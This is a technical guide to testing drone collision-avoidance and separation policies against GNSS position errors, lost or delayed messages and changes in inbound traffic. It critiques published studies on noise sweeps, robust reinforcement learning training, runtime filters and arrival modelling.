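Published accuracy figures are often 95% radii, and treating one as a standard deviation makes the noise far too large. ANAC's *estimated position uncertainty*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, quotes the international definition. It is the radius of a circle around the reported position, chosen so that the true position has a 5% chance of being outside. If the errors on the two axes are independent and Gaussian with the same σ, the chance of an error larger than R is

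exp(−R² / 2σ²)

If the position errors on two axes are independent and Gaussian, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ, 95% of reported positions fall within a radius R ≈ 2.45σ of the truth. A 95% radius of 30 m therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 m per axis. A tester who enters 30 m as σ simulates a sensor with a 95% radius of 73 m, and only 39% of the reported positions fall within 30 m of the truth.

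The drone study by Rahman and colleagues bases its sensor noise on the 30 m accuracy class of ADS-L, a European position broadcast for light aircraft and drones. Rahman and colleagues describe the error as Gaussian but give no standard deviation, so readers cannot tell whether the drones handled a standard deviation of 12 m or 30 m per axis.

Each accuracy class also covers a range of values. *What causes a DUAL XGPS170 to show a GPS accuracy of 30m*, a support page for the flight-planning app ForeFlight, explains that a displayed accuracy of 30 m means a 95% radius between 10 and 30 m. Anyone who takes a class from a standard should also name the version. Rahman and colleagues used the 2022 edition of the ADS-L standard, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since published a second issue of its *Technical Specification for ADS-L transmissions using SRD-860 frequency band* (2025).

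### Measured errors in cities

Buildings corrupt satellite signals in two main ways. A reflection may arrive together with the direct signal, which is called multipath, or a building may block the direct signal so that only reflections arrive. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026), a survey, counts both among the dominant errors in streets lined with tall buildings. Reflected signals travel further, so the measured distance to the satellite is usually too long.

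Peretic, Christie and colleagues (2025) measured these errors for *Empirical Analysis of Multipath and Non-Line-of-Sight Errors on Receiver Measurements* by driving two receivers through central Boston six times. They used a 3D map to determine which satellites were in view. When the direct path was clear, the average error in the distance to a satellite was only 0.5 m for one receiver and 0.3 m for the other, because positive and negative errors mostly cancelled out. More than a fifth of these errors were over 25 m in one direction or the other. When a building blocked the path, the averages were 53.2 m and 22.7 m. The receivers shared an antenna, so much of the difference between them came from their design.

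These are errors in the distance to one satellite, and a receiver combines several distances to find its position. *Geometrical portrait of Multipath error propagation in GNSS Direct Position Estimation* (2025) describes an urban drive in which a distance error of 39.7 m on a single satellite caused a position error of 46.1 m. The ratio between the two errors would vary with satellite geometry. Zongo and colleagues base their 60 m position bound on distance errors that Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues measured in Columbus, Ohio, so the bound is only a rough guide to position errors.

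Position errors can be larger still. *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses data recorded at three ground-level sites in Hong Kong. With standard least-squares positioning, the three-dimensional root-mean-square error was 35 m on a waterfront, 75 m beside a high-rise and 132 m among tall buildings. A method that gives less weight to outlying measurements reduced these errors to 31, 52 and 113 m, so the error model also depends on the receiver's software.

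Large errors were also more common than a Gaussian predicts. For the middle site, Li and colleagues fitted a mixture in which 86% of the distance errors have a standard deviation of 26 m and 14% have a standard deviation of 104 m. About 2.3% of distance errors exceed 150 m under this mixture, compared with about 0.15% under the single Gaussian they fitted to the same data. A test that draws errors from a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation would therefore include far too few of the errors most likely to cause a collision.

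Li and colleagues also give standard deviations of 11, 42 and 62 m for the 3D errors. The rest of the error is not necessarily constant bias, because these figures may describe how much the length of the error varies. In that case, even unbiased Gaussian noise would have a standard deviation of 39% of its root-mean-square error. The ratios at the three sites are 32%, 56% and 47%. Separating bias from random error requires the mean and standard deviation on each axis.

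Drones can fly above some of the reflections, but the Berlin flights suggest that this does not always prevent position errors. One drone's broadcast position was wrong by an average of 41 m east or west and 35 m north or south, and by as much as 74.5 m and 60.8 m respectively. The same equipment showed no comparable error over open countryside. The urban flights lasted only four to five minutes, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

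That broadcast came from an ADS-B unit, the type of transmitter that many crewed aircraft carry, and the unit had its own GNSS antenna. The drone's main receiver was much more accurate, so the drone had an accurate estimate of its own position while its neighbours received a poor one. A simulator that always applies the same error to both positions misses this case.

Legal accuracy limits are loose and useful as stress-test levels, but they are not measurements of typical equipment. eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, the US rule for aircraft that must carry ADS-B, requires position accuracy better than 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) and velocity accuracy better than 10 m/s. A velocity error of 10 m/s would produce a position error of 150 m after 15 seconds. For Remote ID, the identification signal that drones broadcast, the US rule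 reproduced by CustomsMobile requires accuracy of 100 feet (30 m) with 95% probability, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 m per axis.

### Late and missing messages

A delayed position lags the true one by the aircraft's speed times the delay. The Remote ID rule allows one second between measuring a position and broadcasting it, and a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 20 m in that time. The ADS-B rule allows two seconds, but the aircraft must correct for all but 0.6 seconds by projecting its position forward. Both limits cover only the time up to transmission, so a simulator also has to add the time for reception and processing. Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for this error, which always points backwards along the flight path.

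Messages may also be lost. In Berlin, Frickenstein and colleagues received only 28% of the ADS-L messages sent by direct radio, perhaps because of a congested frequency and a simple implementation. All messages sent through the mobile phone network arrived. If one message is sent each second and losses are independent, a 28% reception rate gives an average of 3.6 seconds between received messages and a 4% chance of losing ten in a row.

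Real message losses tend to come in runs, since a building can block the radio path until one of the drones has moved. A simple model switches at random between a clear state, in which most messages arrive, and a blocked state, in which few do. Two links with the same average reception rate can then differ greatly in their longest gap between messages.

The tester also has to decide what the policy receives during a gap. The observation might keep the intruder at its last reported position, project it forward at its last velocity, or leave it out. Projection works well until the intruder turns. Leaving the intruder out may lead the policy to speed up into airspace that the intruder still occupies.

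### Where to add the error

Position data pass through several stages. The receiver computes a position, the radio broadcasts it, and a tracker on the neighbouring drone combines successive reports into a smoother estimate. Software then converts that estimate into the policy's inputs. The effect of a given amount of noise depends on the stage at which it enters.

For example, a tracker might in effect average the last nine independent readings, which would reduce a 12 m random error to 4 m. Successive estimates would have a correlation of 0.89 because they share eight of the nine readings. If the tester skips the tracker and adds independent 12 m noise directly to the policy's input, the noise is three times too large and varies far too much from one estimate to the next. A constant bias, however, passes through the tracker unchanged.

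Adding noise to the raw position tests the whole system, because the tracker then smooths the data, introduces lag and velocity errors, and may reject an impossible jump. Adding noise to the tracker's output is quicker but requires measurements of the tracker's errors. The Hong Kong figures would be unsuitable for the second method because they describe unsmoothed positions.

Adding noise to the policy's input is the simplest choice and suits tests of the network alone, but it can create observations that no real sensor would produce, such as a drone that jumps 60 m in a second while its reported speed stays at 20 m/s. Designers often rescale inputs to a range such as −1 to 1, so noise of 0.05 could mean 5 m for one input and 0.5 m/s for another. The tester should therefore convert the noise back to physical units.

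For broadcasts, the simulator should draw one error per message and give it to every drone that receives the message. If each receiver gets a separate error, the receivers will have different positions for the same sender, which a faulty transmitter would not cause. MVP and the learned policy should also receive the same sequence of errors, added at the same stage.

### When an error matters

In the earlier example, an intruder is 300 m ahead and 40 m to the left, and the distance ahead is shrinking by 20 m/s. An error of 12 m in the distance ahead changes the predicted time of closest approach by 0.6 seconds but leaves the predicted miss distance at 40 m. An error of 12 m to the left increases the predicted miss distance to 52 m, so a conflict with a 50 m protected zone goes undetected. An equal error to the right makes the conflict look worse and prompts a larger manoeuvre.

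In 2022, *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* turned this dependence on geometry into a way of training sensors. It defines a risk ρ(s, ε), the expected future cost of making error ε in state s, and calculates how much the worst error adds:

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

In an aircraft-detection task, ε was 1 if a camera missed an intruder and 0 if it detected it. A miss added the most risk when there was just enough time left to avoid a collision, and little when a collision was already unavoidable. Training detectors on more images from high-weight states reduced NMACs by 33% compared with training on uniformly sampled images. Including the risk in the training objective as well brought the reduction to 37%.

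A tester should check two of the study's assumptions before copying them. The study excluded systems that filter observations over time, although most trackers do this. It also assumed that false detections do not reduce safety. That may be reasonable with one intruder, but at a busy landing site, a drone that manoeuvres to avoid a false detection can move towards a real aircraft nearby.

A noise test should record the time to closest approach and the true miss distance when each error occurs, because an average over random encounters may mostly reflect errors that could not have changed the outcome. Automated search can look for harmful sequences of errors directly, but it needs the same limits on the errors the sensor can produce.

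### Scoring on true positions

Safety scores must come from the simulator's true positions, because reported positions can hide a real loss of separation or create a false one. If two drones with 50 m protected zones stay 60 m apart, and their relative position has an independent error of 17 m per axis, each report has about a 23% chance of putting them less than 50 m apart. Over ten reports, the chance of at least one false loss of separation is about 93%. The smallest reported distance is especially misleading, because it tends to come from a report whose error made the drones appear closer than they were.

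A flight test has no perfect record of the truth, so the tester needs an independent reference that is much more accurate than the sensor under test. The reference's own error limits how small a sensor error the test can measure. The Berlin team gives a worst-case accuracy of about 1.2 m for its reference, which is ample for detecting a 50 m offset but coarse for judging a relative error of half a metre.

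### A checklist for the noise model

A published noise model should be detailed enough for someone else to generate the same errors. This is a possible specification for the warehouse roof, with invented values.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity and stage | Horizontal position in each broadcast, before the tracker |
| Distribution and size | Gaussian, 12.3 m standard deviation per axis (95% radius 30 m) |
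| Correlation in time | Time constant of 20 s; starting error drawn from the same distribution |
| Constant bias | None in the main test; 40 m on one drone in a separate test |
| Correlation between drones | 0.2 on each axis |
| Ownship position | Same receiver and same error as its broadcast |
| Velocity | Measured separately; 0.5 m/s standard deviation per axis |
| Large errors | Separate test with the 86%/14% mixture, rescaled to position error |
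| Message rate and losses | One a second; 90% arrive in the clear state and 10% in the blocked state; mean durations 30 s and 5 s |
| Delay | 1 s, without correction |
| Action during a gap | Project forward for 5 s, then mark the intruder as lost |
| Missed and false detections | No camera or radar; no ghost intruders |
| Worst-case error | Not included |
| Comparison | Same error sequences for MVP and the learned policy |
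| Scoring | True positions at every simulation step |
| Evidence and reproduction | Source of every value, software version and random seeds |

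## Running noise sweeps and reading their results

A noise sweep runs the same traffic at a range of error sizes, starting from zero, using an error model like the one in the checklist. Plotting a safety measure against error size gives a degradation curve. Few published studies include a full curve for drone separation, and some test only one noise level.

### Geometric methods with a 30 m error

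The U-space drone study by Rahman and colleagues compared MVP with two forms of the velocity obstacle method, which finds the ownship velocities that would lead into the intruder's protected zone and then selects a velocity at the edge of that set. In the "optimal change" form, both drones change to the nearest safe velocity. In the "priority-based" form, right-of-way rules determine which drone manoeuvres.

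Each scenario had two drones. The ownship flew at 20 knots, and the intruder flew at 5, 15, 25 or 35 knots on one of 360 headings, one degree apart. Each combination of speed and heading had 500 runs, for a total of 720,000 encounters per method. The protected zone was 50 m and the look-ahead time was 15 seconds.

| Method | Conflicts resolved without a loss of separation | Spread |
|---|---|---|
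| MVP | 98.5% | ±0.9 points |
| Velocity obstacle, optimal change | 98.3% | ±2.4 points |
| Velocity obstacle, priority-based | 96.0% | ±3.6 points |

The first two averages are nearly equal, but their spreads differ. If the spread is the standard deviation across combinations of heading and speed, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.5 points with 500 runs per combination. In that case, MVP's success depended little on geometry, while most of the variation in the other two methods was not due to chance.

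The ranking of the two velocity obstacle methods also reversed with the angle between the drones' courses. With a 15-knot intruder and courses up to 45° apart, the optimal-change form resolved 94% of conflicts and the priority-based form 98%. Between 90° and 135°, they resolved 100% and 92%. An average over all headings weights head-on and nearly parallel encounters equally, but drones merging towards a landing site mostly meet at shallow angles, so the 94% is more relevant to them than the 98.3% average.

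Rahman and colleagues suspected that MVP did better at shallow angles because it makes slightly larger velocity changes. They tested this by scaling the velocity obstacle method's changes by factors of 1.10 and 1.15. The scaled method prevented fewer losses of separation than the unscaled one, and the fewest at 1.15. They conclude that small errors in the commanded velocity build up differently under the two methods. In one encounter with courses 5° apart, the ownship's forward position after a minute had a standard deviation of 7 m under MVP and 24 m under the unscaled velocity obstacle method.

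The study gives MVP's average closest approach as 44 m. That figure must cover only the encounters that ended in a loss of separation, because in the other 98.5% the drones stayed at least 50 m apart. The average intrusion was therefore about 6 m deep.

The study used only one noise level, so these results give one point on a degradation curve. It also had no run with exact positions, so the number of MVP's failures caused by the noise is unknown. In a follow-up, Rahman and colleagues separated position error from velocity error by disturbing position while keeping velocity exact, and then the reverse. They judged each manoeuvre after moving the aircraft forward by one second. This isolates the effect of an error on a single decision, but a drone in flight gets another report a second later and can correct itself.

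### Learned policies with random noise

Waltz and colleagues tested their landing policy at three noise levels, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 100 m on each axis. The simulator drew a new error for every aircraft each second, and they ran each traffic level 30 times. Flight stayed smooth and safe with 10 and 20 m noise. With 100 m noise, aircraft came within 100 m of each other more often, and some came within 10 m, which was counted as an accident.

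They attribute the robustness mainly to the network's memory, which covers the current observation and the two before it. Averaging three independent errors would reduce a 20 m error only to about 12 m, so other features of the design may matter as much. An aircraft could turn by no more than 5° per second, which limits the effect of any single bad reading. The reward also penalised closeness at separations well above the 100 m limit, much like the clearance term in Hao's robot-arm experiment. In a noise-free test with twelve aircraft, none came within 300 m of another, and errors of 20 m are small compared with that spacing. Retraining the policy without the memory would show how much the memory contributes.

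The gap between the 20 and 100 m noise levels is also too wide. Safety gets worse somewhere in that range, and many of the urban position errors measured in Berlin and Hong Kong fall within it. Testing at 30, 45 and 70 m would have been more informative than testing at both 10 and 20 m.

Vlaskin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a policy should be trained with noise. They trained one policy on exact positions and another with Gaussian noise on the observed positions, then compared both with MVP. The two policies had similar numbers of losses of separation, consistently fewer than MVP. Both policies mostly resolved conflicts by changing speed while staying on course.

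Robustness to noise is measured by the increase in losses from the zero-noise result, so comparing a policy's robustness with MVP's requires both methods' counts at zero noise. Vlaskin and colleagues interpret the lower count under noise as better robustness, but a policy can have fewer losses under noise simply because it has fewer under all conditions.

### Errors aimed at the policy

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of robust training. The simulated delivery drones fly along two routes, each about 10 km long, that cross and later merge. Drones enter each route at random intervals of at least 30 seconds, and the policy controls only their speed.

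The errors follow the worst-case model described earlier: with probability R, the simulator moves every input by its full bound to lower a trained network's estimate V of future reward. The reason for using the full bound is that V is roughly linear close to the true state S:

V(observation) ≈ V(S) + ∇V · (observation − S)

A linear function on a box-shaped region has its minimum at a corner, so each input is shifted by the maximum allowed amount. This takes one gradient calculation instead of a search. The linear approximation is good for small shifts, but a 60 m shift is more than half of the study's 100 m NMAC distance. The network's gradient also changes abruptly at some points, as Zongo and colleagues acknowledge, so the chosen corner may not be the true minimum.

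In the first stage of training, an ordinary policy learns from exact observations. In the second, the team freezes this network and uses its value estimate to generate errors for a second policy, which trains at corruption rates from 0 to 0.5. The second policy also receives two penalties based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An invariance penalty applies if corrupting an observation changes the second policy's action probabilities. An anchoring penalty applies if its behaviour on correct observations drifts from the ordinary policy's.

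Zongo and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each policy at each corruption rate R. With correct observations, the two policies were about equally safe. The ordinary policy had almost no NMACs up to R ≈ 0.25, and the robust policy almost none up to R ≈ 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 NMACs per episode and the robust policy about 5.

Removing either penalty made the policy perform worse. With the invariance penalty alone, the policy had many NMACs even at R = 0, possibly because a policy can avoid this penalty completely by giving the same command whatever it observes. With the anchoring penalty alone, the policy did well at low corruption rates but deteriorated sharply beyond R ≈ 0.5.

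### What the corruption rate means

At a corruption rate R of 0.35, most errors are brief. Each second is corrupted independently, so the average run of corrupted seconds lasts 1/(1 − R) seconds, which is 1.3 seconds at R = 0.25, 1.5 seconds at R = 0.35 and 20 seconds at R = 0.95. One bad reading can change a drone's speed by at most 2.57 m/s, and the policy can reverse the change at the next correct reading.

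The flat part of the curve may therefore show only that the policies tolerate short interruptions, but a reflected GPS signal can last much longer. To cover longer interruptions, a tester could still corrupt 35% of the seconds but group them into blocks of about 20 seconds. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink when an attack persists.

The "worst case" in this formula is the observation with the lowest estimated reward, which need not lead to the worst outcome. Because the reward penalises closeness, this observation will often make the intruders look closer than they are. An attacker trying to cause a collision would instead choose the observation that leads to the most harmful action, and that observation might make a nearby intruder look far away.

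Zongo and colleagues also do not say whether the test errors came from the same source as the training errors, only that both policies faced "the same conditions". If the ordinary policy's network generated the errors in both training and testing, the robust policy had trained on the errors it later faced, while the ordinary policy faced errors designed around its own value estimates. A fairer comparison would test each policy on errors generated from its own network and on errors from a third network that neither policy had encountered.

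### A bound that rules nothing out

Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm that corrupted observations can do:

expected loss of value ≤ [γR / (1 − γ)] × Q × √(2B)

Q is the largest absolute value of the total discounted reward expected after any action, and γ is the discount factor. B is a limit on the average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities given correct observations and its action probabilities given corrupted ones.

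The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. This gives a maximum loss of Q√(2B) for each corrupted decision. A proportion R of decisions are corrupted, and adding up their discounted losses gives the factor γR/(1 − γ).

The study sets γ = 0.99 but does not report the value of B that the policy achieved. For illustration, suppose that B = 0.01. (The weight on the invariance penalty is also 0.01, but that is a different quantity.) At R = 0.35, the bound is

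(0.99 × 0.35 / 0.01) × √0.02 × Q ≈ 4.9Q

Every reward in this task is zero or negative, so expected totals lie between −Q and 0 and cannot differ by more than Q. The bound on the loss is almost five times this maximum, so it rules nothing out. At R = 0.35, it would rule something out only if B were below about 0.0004. At B = 0.01, R would have to be below about 0.07.

Even a tighter bound would not directly limit the number of NMACs, because it limits lost reward, which also includes penalties for changing speed. The bound is linear in R, but the measured curve can be flat at first and steep later, as long as it stays below the bound.

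### Correcting the observations in flight

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (July 2026) tried to protect a policy trained only on exact observations. It used the same type of drone and the same simulated routes, with about 65 drones per episode.

The study also uses R, but its R sets the size of an error that affects every observation. At R = 0.5, Zongo and colleagues' model gives errors of up to 60 m per coordinate in half of the seconds, while the July model gives errors of up to 30 m in every second. The July model's errors also make intruders look farther away and make approaching drones seem to be moving apart.

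The study tested two filters. Both estimate the most dangerous traffic consistent with the observation. To do this, they move the ownship and intruder towards each other by an assumed maximum error. The action filter uses this estimate to check the policy's command and replaces the command if it breaks a safety rule. The observation filter gives the estimate to the policy, which then chooses the command.

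The action filter made almost no difference to safety. In its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every command when the real error was small, but this did not help. According to the study, this is because the safety rule covers only the next second and interrupts manoeuvres that the policy spreads over many seconds.

The observation filter worked much better. These results are for an assumed maximum error of 42 m per coordinate, with 100 episodes in each setting.

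| R | NMACs per episode without filter | NMACs per episode with observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Across all levels tested, the filter reduced the average number of NMACs per episode from 0.24 to 0.02. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 m.

The test suits the filter unusually well because the simulated errors make the drones appear farther apart, and the filter moves their observed positions closer together. At R = 0.7, the real and assumed errors are the same size, so the filter should come close to restoring the true positions. If a GPS fault made an intruder look closer than it was, the filter would increase the error. With correct observations, NMACs rose from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes with the filter. Those counts are too small to be sure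 that the increase is real, but the filter could plausibly do harm because it introduces an error of up to 84 m per axis in the relative position.

Making every intruder look closer is also similar to enlarging the protected zone. MVP can use a larger zone without any learning, and designers can train a policy with one. The study did not compare the filter with either of these options. It also did not measure delay, although it notes that the filter makes drones slow down earlier and more often.

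The unfiltered policy had 0.67 NMACs per episode at R = 1, far fewer than the 18 that Zongo and colleagues found at R = 0.95. Both models produce errors of up to 60 m almost all the time at these levels, so the frequency of errors cannot explain much of the difference. The direction of the errors, the accuracy of headings (which the July study assumed to be perfect), the traffic and the training run could all contribute, so the two results do not belong on the same curve.

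Adding noise on purpose is an older way of adjusting a policy's inputs. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, made five slightly altered copies of each observation, ran the policy on each copy and took a majority vote of the resulting actions. They trained an airliner policy on one set of routes and tested it on three others, with 50 simulations in each case. On one of the new sets, the average number of aircraft that left the sector without a loss of separation rose from 24.6 to 28.6. Randomly switching off parts of the network also helped, but combining the two methods never did better than the better method alone. The test included new routes but no separate sensor errors, so it does not show that voting protects against errors in position data.

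In *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) also found that added noise sometimes improved a drone's performance during testing, so a degradation curve can fall before it rises. They found that smoothing filters helped when the sensor noise was unbiased, which is consistent with the earlier averaging calculation.

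### Reading a degradation curve

The horizontal axis should show a physical quantity, or at least come with a conversion to one. An R of 0.5 can mean full-sized errors half the time or half-sized errors all the time. A curve also applies only to the kind of error tested.

The value at zero noise shows how safe the policy is before the sensors get worse. A policy that is already bad can have a flat curve without being robust. *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated unmanned vessel. A standard learning method called DQN had a 57% collision rate at all three noise levels and reached its goal in no more than 4% of episodes.

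A flat section may also result from the scale of the graph. Without the filter, the July study's NMAC rate rose from 0.02 per episode at R = 0 to 0.19 at R = 0.25, nearly a tenfold increase. On a graph whose vertical axis runs to 18, both values would look like zero. The number of events is therefore more useful than a description such as "near-zero". A logarithmic axis can show small rates, but it needs a separate mark for noise levels with no events.

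The knee is the point where a flat curve starts to rise steeply. Its apparent position depends on the axes and the spacing of the noise levels, so it is more useful to find where the curve crosses a safety limit set in advance. With a limit of 0.25 NMACs per episode, the July study's unfiltered policy would pass at R = 0.35, fail at 0.50 and pass again at 0.75. But the counts of 31 events at 0.50 and 23 at 0.75 could easily differ by chance, so the second pass is weak evidence of safety. The cautious reading is that the policy tolerates errors up to 0.35. Testing more levels between 0.35 and 0.50 would locate the crossing more precisely.

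Shading around a curve means different things in different studies. Zongo and colleagues shade one standard deviation across episodes, which shows how much individual episodes vary. The July study shades one standard error, which shows the uncertainty in the average. With 100 episodes, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so shading it makes the band ten times wider for the same results. Neither kind of shading shows how much the result would change if the policy were trained again.

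Averages also don't show how failures cluster. A rate of 0.19 could come from 19 episodes with one NMAC each or from a single episode with 19. The second pattern might mean that one bad manoeuvre set off a chain of others, which is a different problem from occasionally missing an intruder. Plotting delay against the same noise levels would show whether a policy stays safe only by slowing the traffic.

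### Does training with noise help?

Zongo and colleagues found a large benefit from training with corrupted observations, while Vlaskin and colleagues found little difference from training with Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues' vessel study falls between these two. Their vessel used a laser scanner to avoid six obstacles in a simulated sea with four whirlpools and no other vessels. They compared IQN, a method that learns the distribution of possible rewards instead of only their average, with a version that gives extra weight to the types of noise that cause the most trouble. They trained both methods with noisy readings, using nine random seeds for each.

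| Noise level | IQN success | Robust version success | IQN collisions | Robust version collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 63% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 55% | 45% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 42% | 57% | 55% |

In this table, both methods choose the action with the highest expected reward. At the highest noise level, the study reports a 13.51% improvement in success and a 12.28% reduction in collisions. The collision figure compares IQN, which had a 57% collision rate, with a version of the robust method that chose actions more cautiously. That version had a 50% collision rate, but it succeeded in only 30% of episodes, fewer than IQN. When both methods chose actions the same way, the robust method's collision rate was 55%. The study had no noise-free level, so it does not show how much of the 37% collision rate at the lowest noise level came from noise.

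Several differences between the studies could explain their disagreement, including the type of sensor error. Independent Gaussian errors partly cancel over successive decisions, so a policy trained on exact positions may already handle them well. The errors used by Zongo and colleagues always push towards a lower estimated reward and are less likely to cancel, which gives a policy more to learn from them.

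The size of the errors also matters. Zongo and colleagues' two policies had similar NMAC counts up to R ≈ 0.25, so if the sweep had stopped there, the robust training would have seemed to make almost no difference to collisions. Vlaskin and colleagues may have found little difference for the same reason, if their noise was small compared with the space the drones kept between them.

The training methods also differed in more than noise. Zongo and colleagues gave their robust policy extra penalties and a second training stage, and did not compare it with a policy trained on ordinary random noise. Their tests without one of the penalties suggest that exposure to errors may account for part of the benefit. The version with only the anchoring penalty deteriorated sharply at about R = 0.5, while the ordinary policy began to fail at about 0.25. Differences between training runs could also account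 for some of this gap.

Together, these studies give reasonable evidence that learned policies can tolerate brief or random position errors that are small compared with their usual spacing. The evidence is much weaker for errors that last half a minute. The studies also do not establish that training with noise is the best way to gain robustness, since a policy trained this way may do better simply because it learns to keep more distance.

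A direct test would be to train the same policy in four ways: with exact positions, with independent noise, with biases lasting about 30 seconds, and with exact positions but a larger protected zone. The tester would train each version with several random seeds, then run every trained policy under each type of error and with no error. If the larger zone worked as well as training with noise, designers could get the same protection more simply, and MVP could use the larger zone too.

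## Describing inbound traffic and testing a change in it

A traffic test keeps the sensing the same and changes which vehicles arrive, when and from where they arrive, and how they behave. The example claim for the warehouse roof allowed "one to three arrivals a minute from the directions in the training scenarios", which is too vague to simulate. Three drones a minute could arrive evenly spaced or all at once, and they might or might not give way to each other.

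### What to specify

The example values in this table are invented.

| Property | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate and bunching | Average rate, distribution of gaps, minimum gap | 1 a minute, random gaps, no minimum |
| Direction | Share of arrivals from each bearing | 60% north, 40% west |
| Speed | Distribution for each type and direction | 15–20 m/s |
| Vehicle type | Share of each type, with its speed and turning limits | 90% own drones, 10% another operator's |
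| Number present | Average and maximum, measured under each policy | Average 6, maximum 13 |
| Route structure | Routes, merges, crossings and altitudes | Two routes that merge 1 km from the roof |
| Cooperation | Which vehicles broadcast, which avoid others, and how | All broadcast; visitors hold their course |

The properties of inbound traffic, such as speed and direction, often depend on one another. If all the slow, heavy drones come from the west, a simulator that draws speed and direction independently will also send slow drones in from the north, where they will hold up traffic they would never meet in reality.

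The direction of inbound traffic matters most for policies that control only speed, such as those of Zongo and colleagues and of Aziz and Wei. Katz and colleagues found that speed advice alone cannot resolve a head-on encounter at the same altitude, because slowing down only delays the collision. It also worked poorly when one aircraft was overtaking another. If a new depot sends drones head-on into the existing stream, retraining a speed-only policy will not enable it to resolve those encounters.

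Recorded traffic can supply starting values. *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026), a study of aircraft moving on the ground, tested at 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the density of the busiest hour in two weeks of airport recordings, which had 42 aircraft. These test levels are based on real traffic, although two weeks may miss the busiest day of the year. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) divides the airspace around an airport into cells and counts the recorded aircraft positions in each. A slow aircraft is recorded more times in a cell than a fast one, so the count measures how full a cell is, not how many aircraft enter it.

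Recordings of broadcasts omit aircraft that do not broadcast. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, a study from Amazon Prime Air, warn that crewed aircraft at low altitude may not carry ADS-B. Without it, a drone can reliably detect them only within a kilometre, which leaves seconds to react. Drones from different operators also already share airspace. The delivery company Flytrex reported nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlap with other operators' flights, according to sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026).

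### Random arrivals

The simplest model of random arrivals is the Poisson process, in which a drone is equally likely to arrive at any moment, regardless of when the last one came. If the average rate is λ, the probability that a gap is shorter than g is

1 − exp(−λg)

At one arrival a minute, 39% of gaps are shorter than 30 seconds, compared with 63% at two a minute. There are also twice as many gaps, so doubling the traffic more than triples how often one drone closely follows another, from about 24 times an hour to about 76. Evenly spaced arrivals at one a minute would produce no short gaps, so tests in two simulators with the same average rate can be very different.

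Real arrivals may be more regular than a Poisson process, because a launch pad needs time between flights or a scheduler spaces them out. They may also be more bunched, for example when a gust of wind delays several drones that then leave together. How much of the spacing will happen before take-off is not settled. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the drone company Wing and Robinson Helicopter differ over strategic methods, which plan separation in advance, and dynamic methods, which maintain it during flight.

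Many training simulators impose a minimum gap on each route, such as the 30 seconds used by Zongo and colleagues. Aziz and Wei draw the spacing uniformly at random between 60 and 1,200 seconds. A minimum on each route does not guarantee one where the routes merge. Suppose two routes each deliver a drone exactly every two minutes, with the offset between them drawn at random for each episode. In half of the episodes, every other gap at the merge is under 30 seconds, and in the rest, none is. An average over all episodes would hide this difference.

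### Density is partly an outcome

The number of drones in the air depends on the policy as well as on the arrivals. Over a long period,

average number present = arrival rate × average time in the airspace

By Little's law, the average number of drones in the air equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average flight time. In the earlier invented comparison, flights took 6 minutes under policy A and 9 minutes under policy B. With one arrival a minute, policy A has an average of six drones in the air and policy B has nine. Six drones make 15 pairs and nine make 36, so policy B has more than twice as many pairs to keep apart with the same arrivals. If the extra pairs cause more braking, flights take even longer. When drones arrive faster than they can land, the queue keeps growing and the result depends on when the episode ends.

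For this reason, the tester should fix the arrival schedule, run every policy on it, and report the number of aircraft present as a result. Grouping episodes afterwards by the largest number of aircraft present at any time, as Aziz and Wei do, can mislead. A policy that slows its aircraft will move some episodes from the "6–10" group to the "11+" group, so the same group contains different schedules under different policies.

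Failures can also reduce the traffic. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the simulator removes both drones after an NMAC. Drones that fail at a merge never reach the crossing further on, so the crossing is an easier test for a policy that handles merges poorly. Dividing the number of failures at each point by the number of drones that reach it removes some of this bias, but the traffic at the crossing is still lighter than it should be.

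### Encounter models

To test avoidance of aircraft from outside the drone network, engineers usually simulate isolated pairs of aircraft instead of a whole traffic stream. They draw the pairs from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how engineers build one by searching recorded radar tracks for encounters, extracting variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate, and fitting a joint probability distribution to them. The distribution has to be joint because the variables are related. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster.

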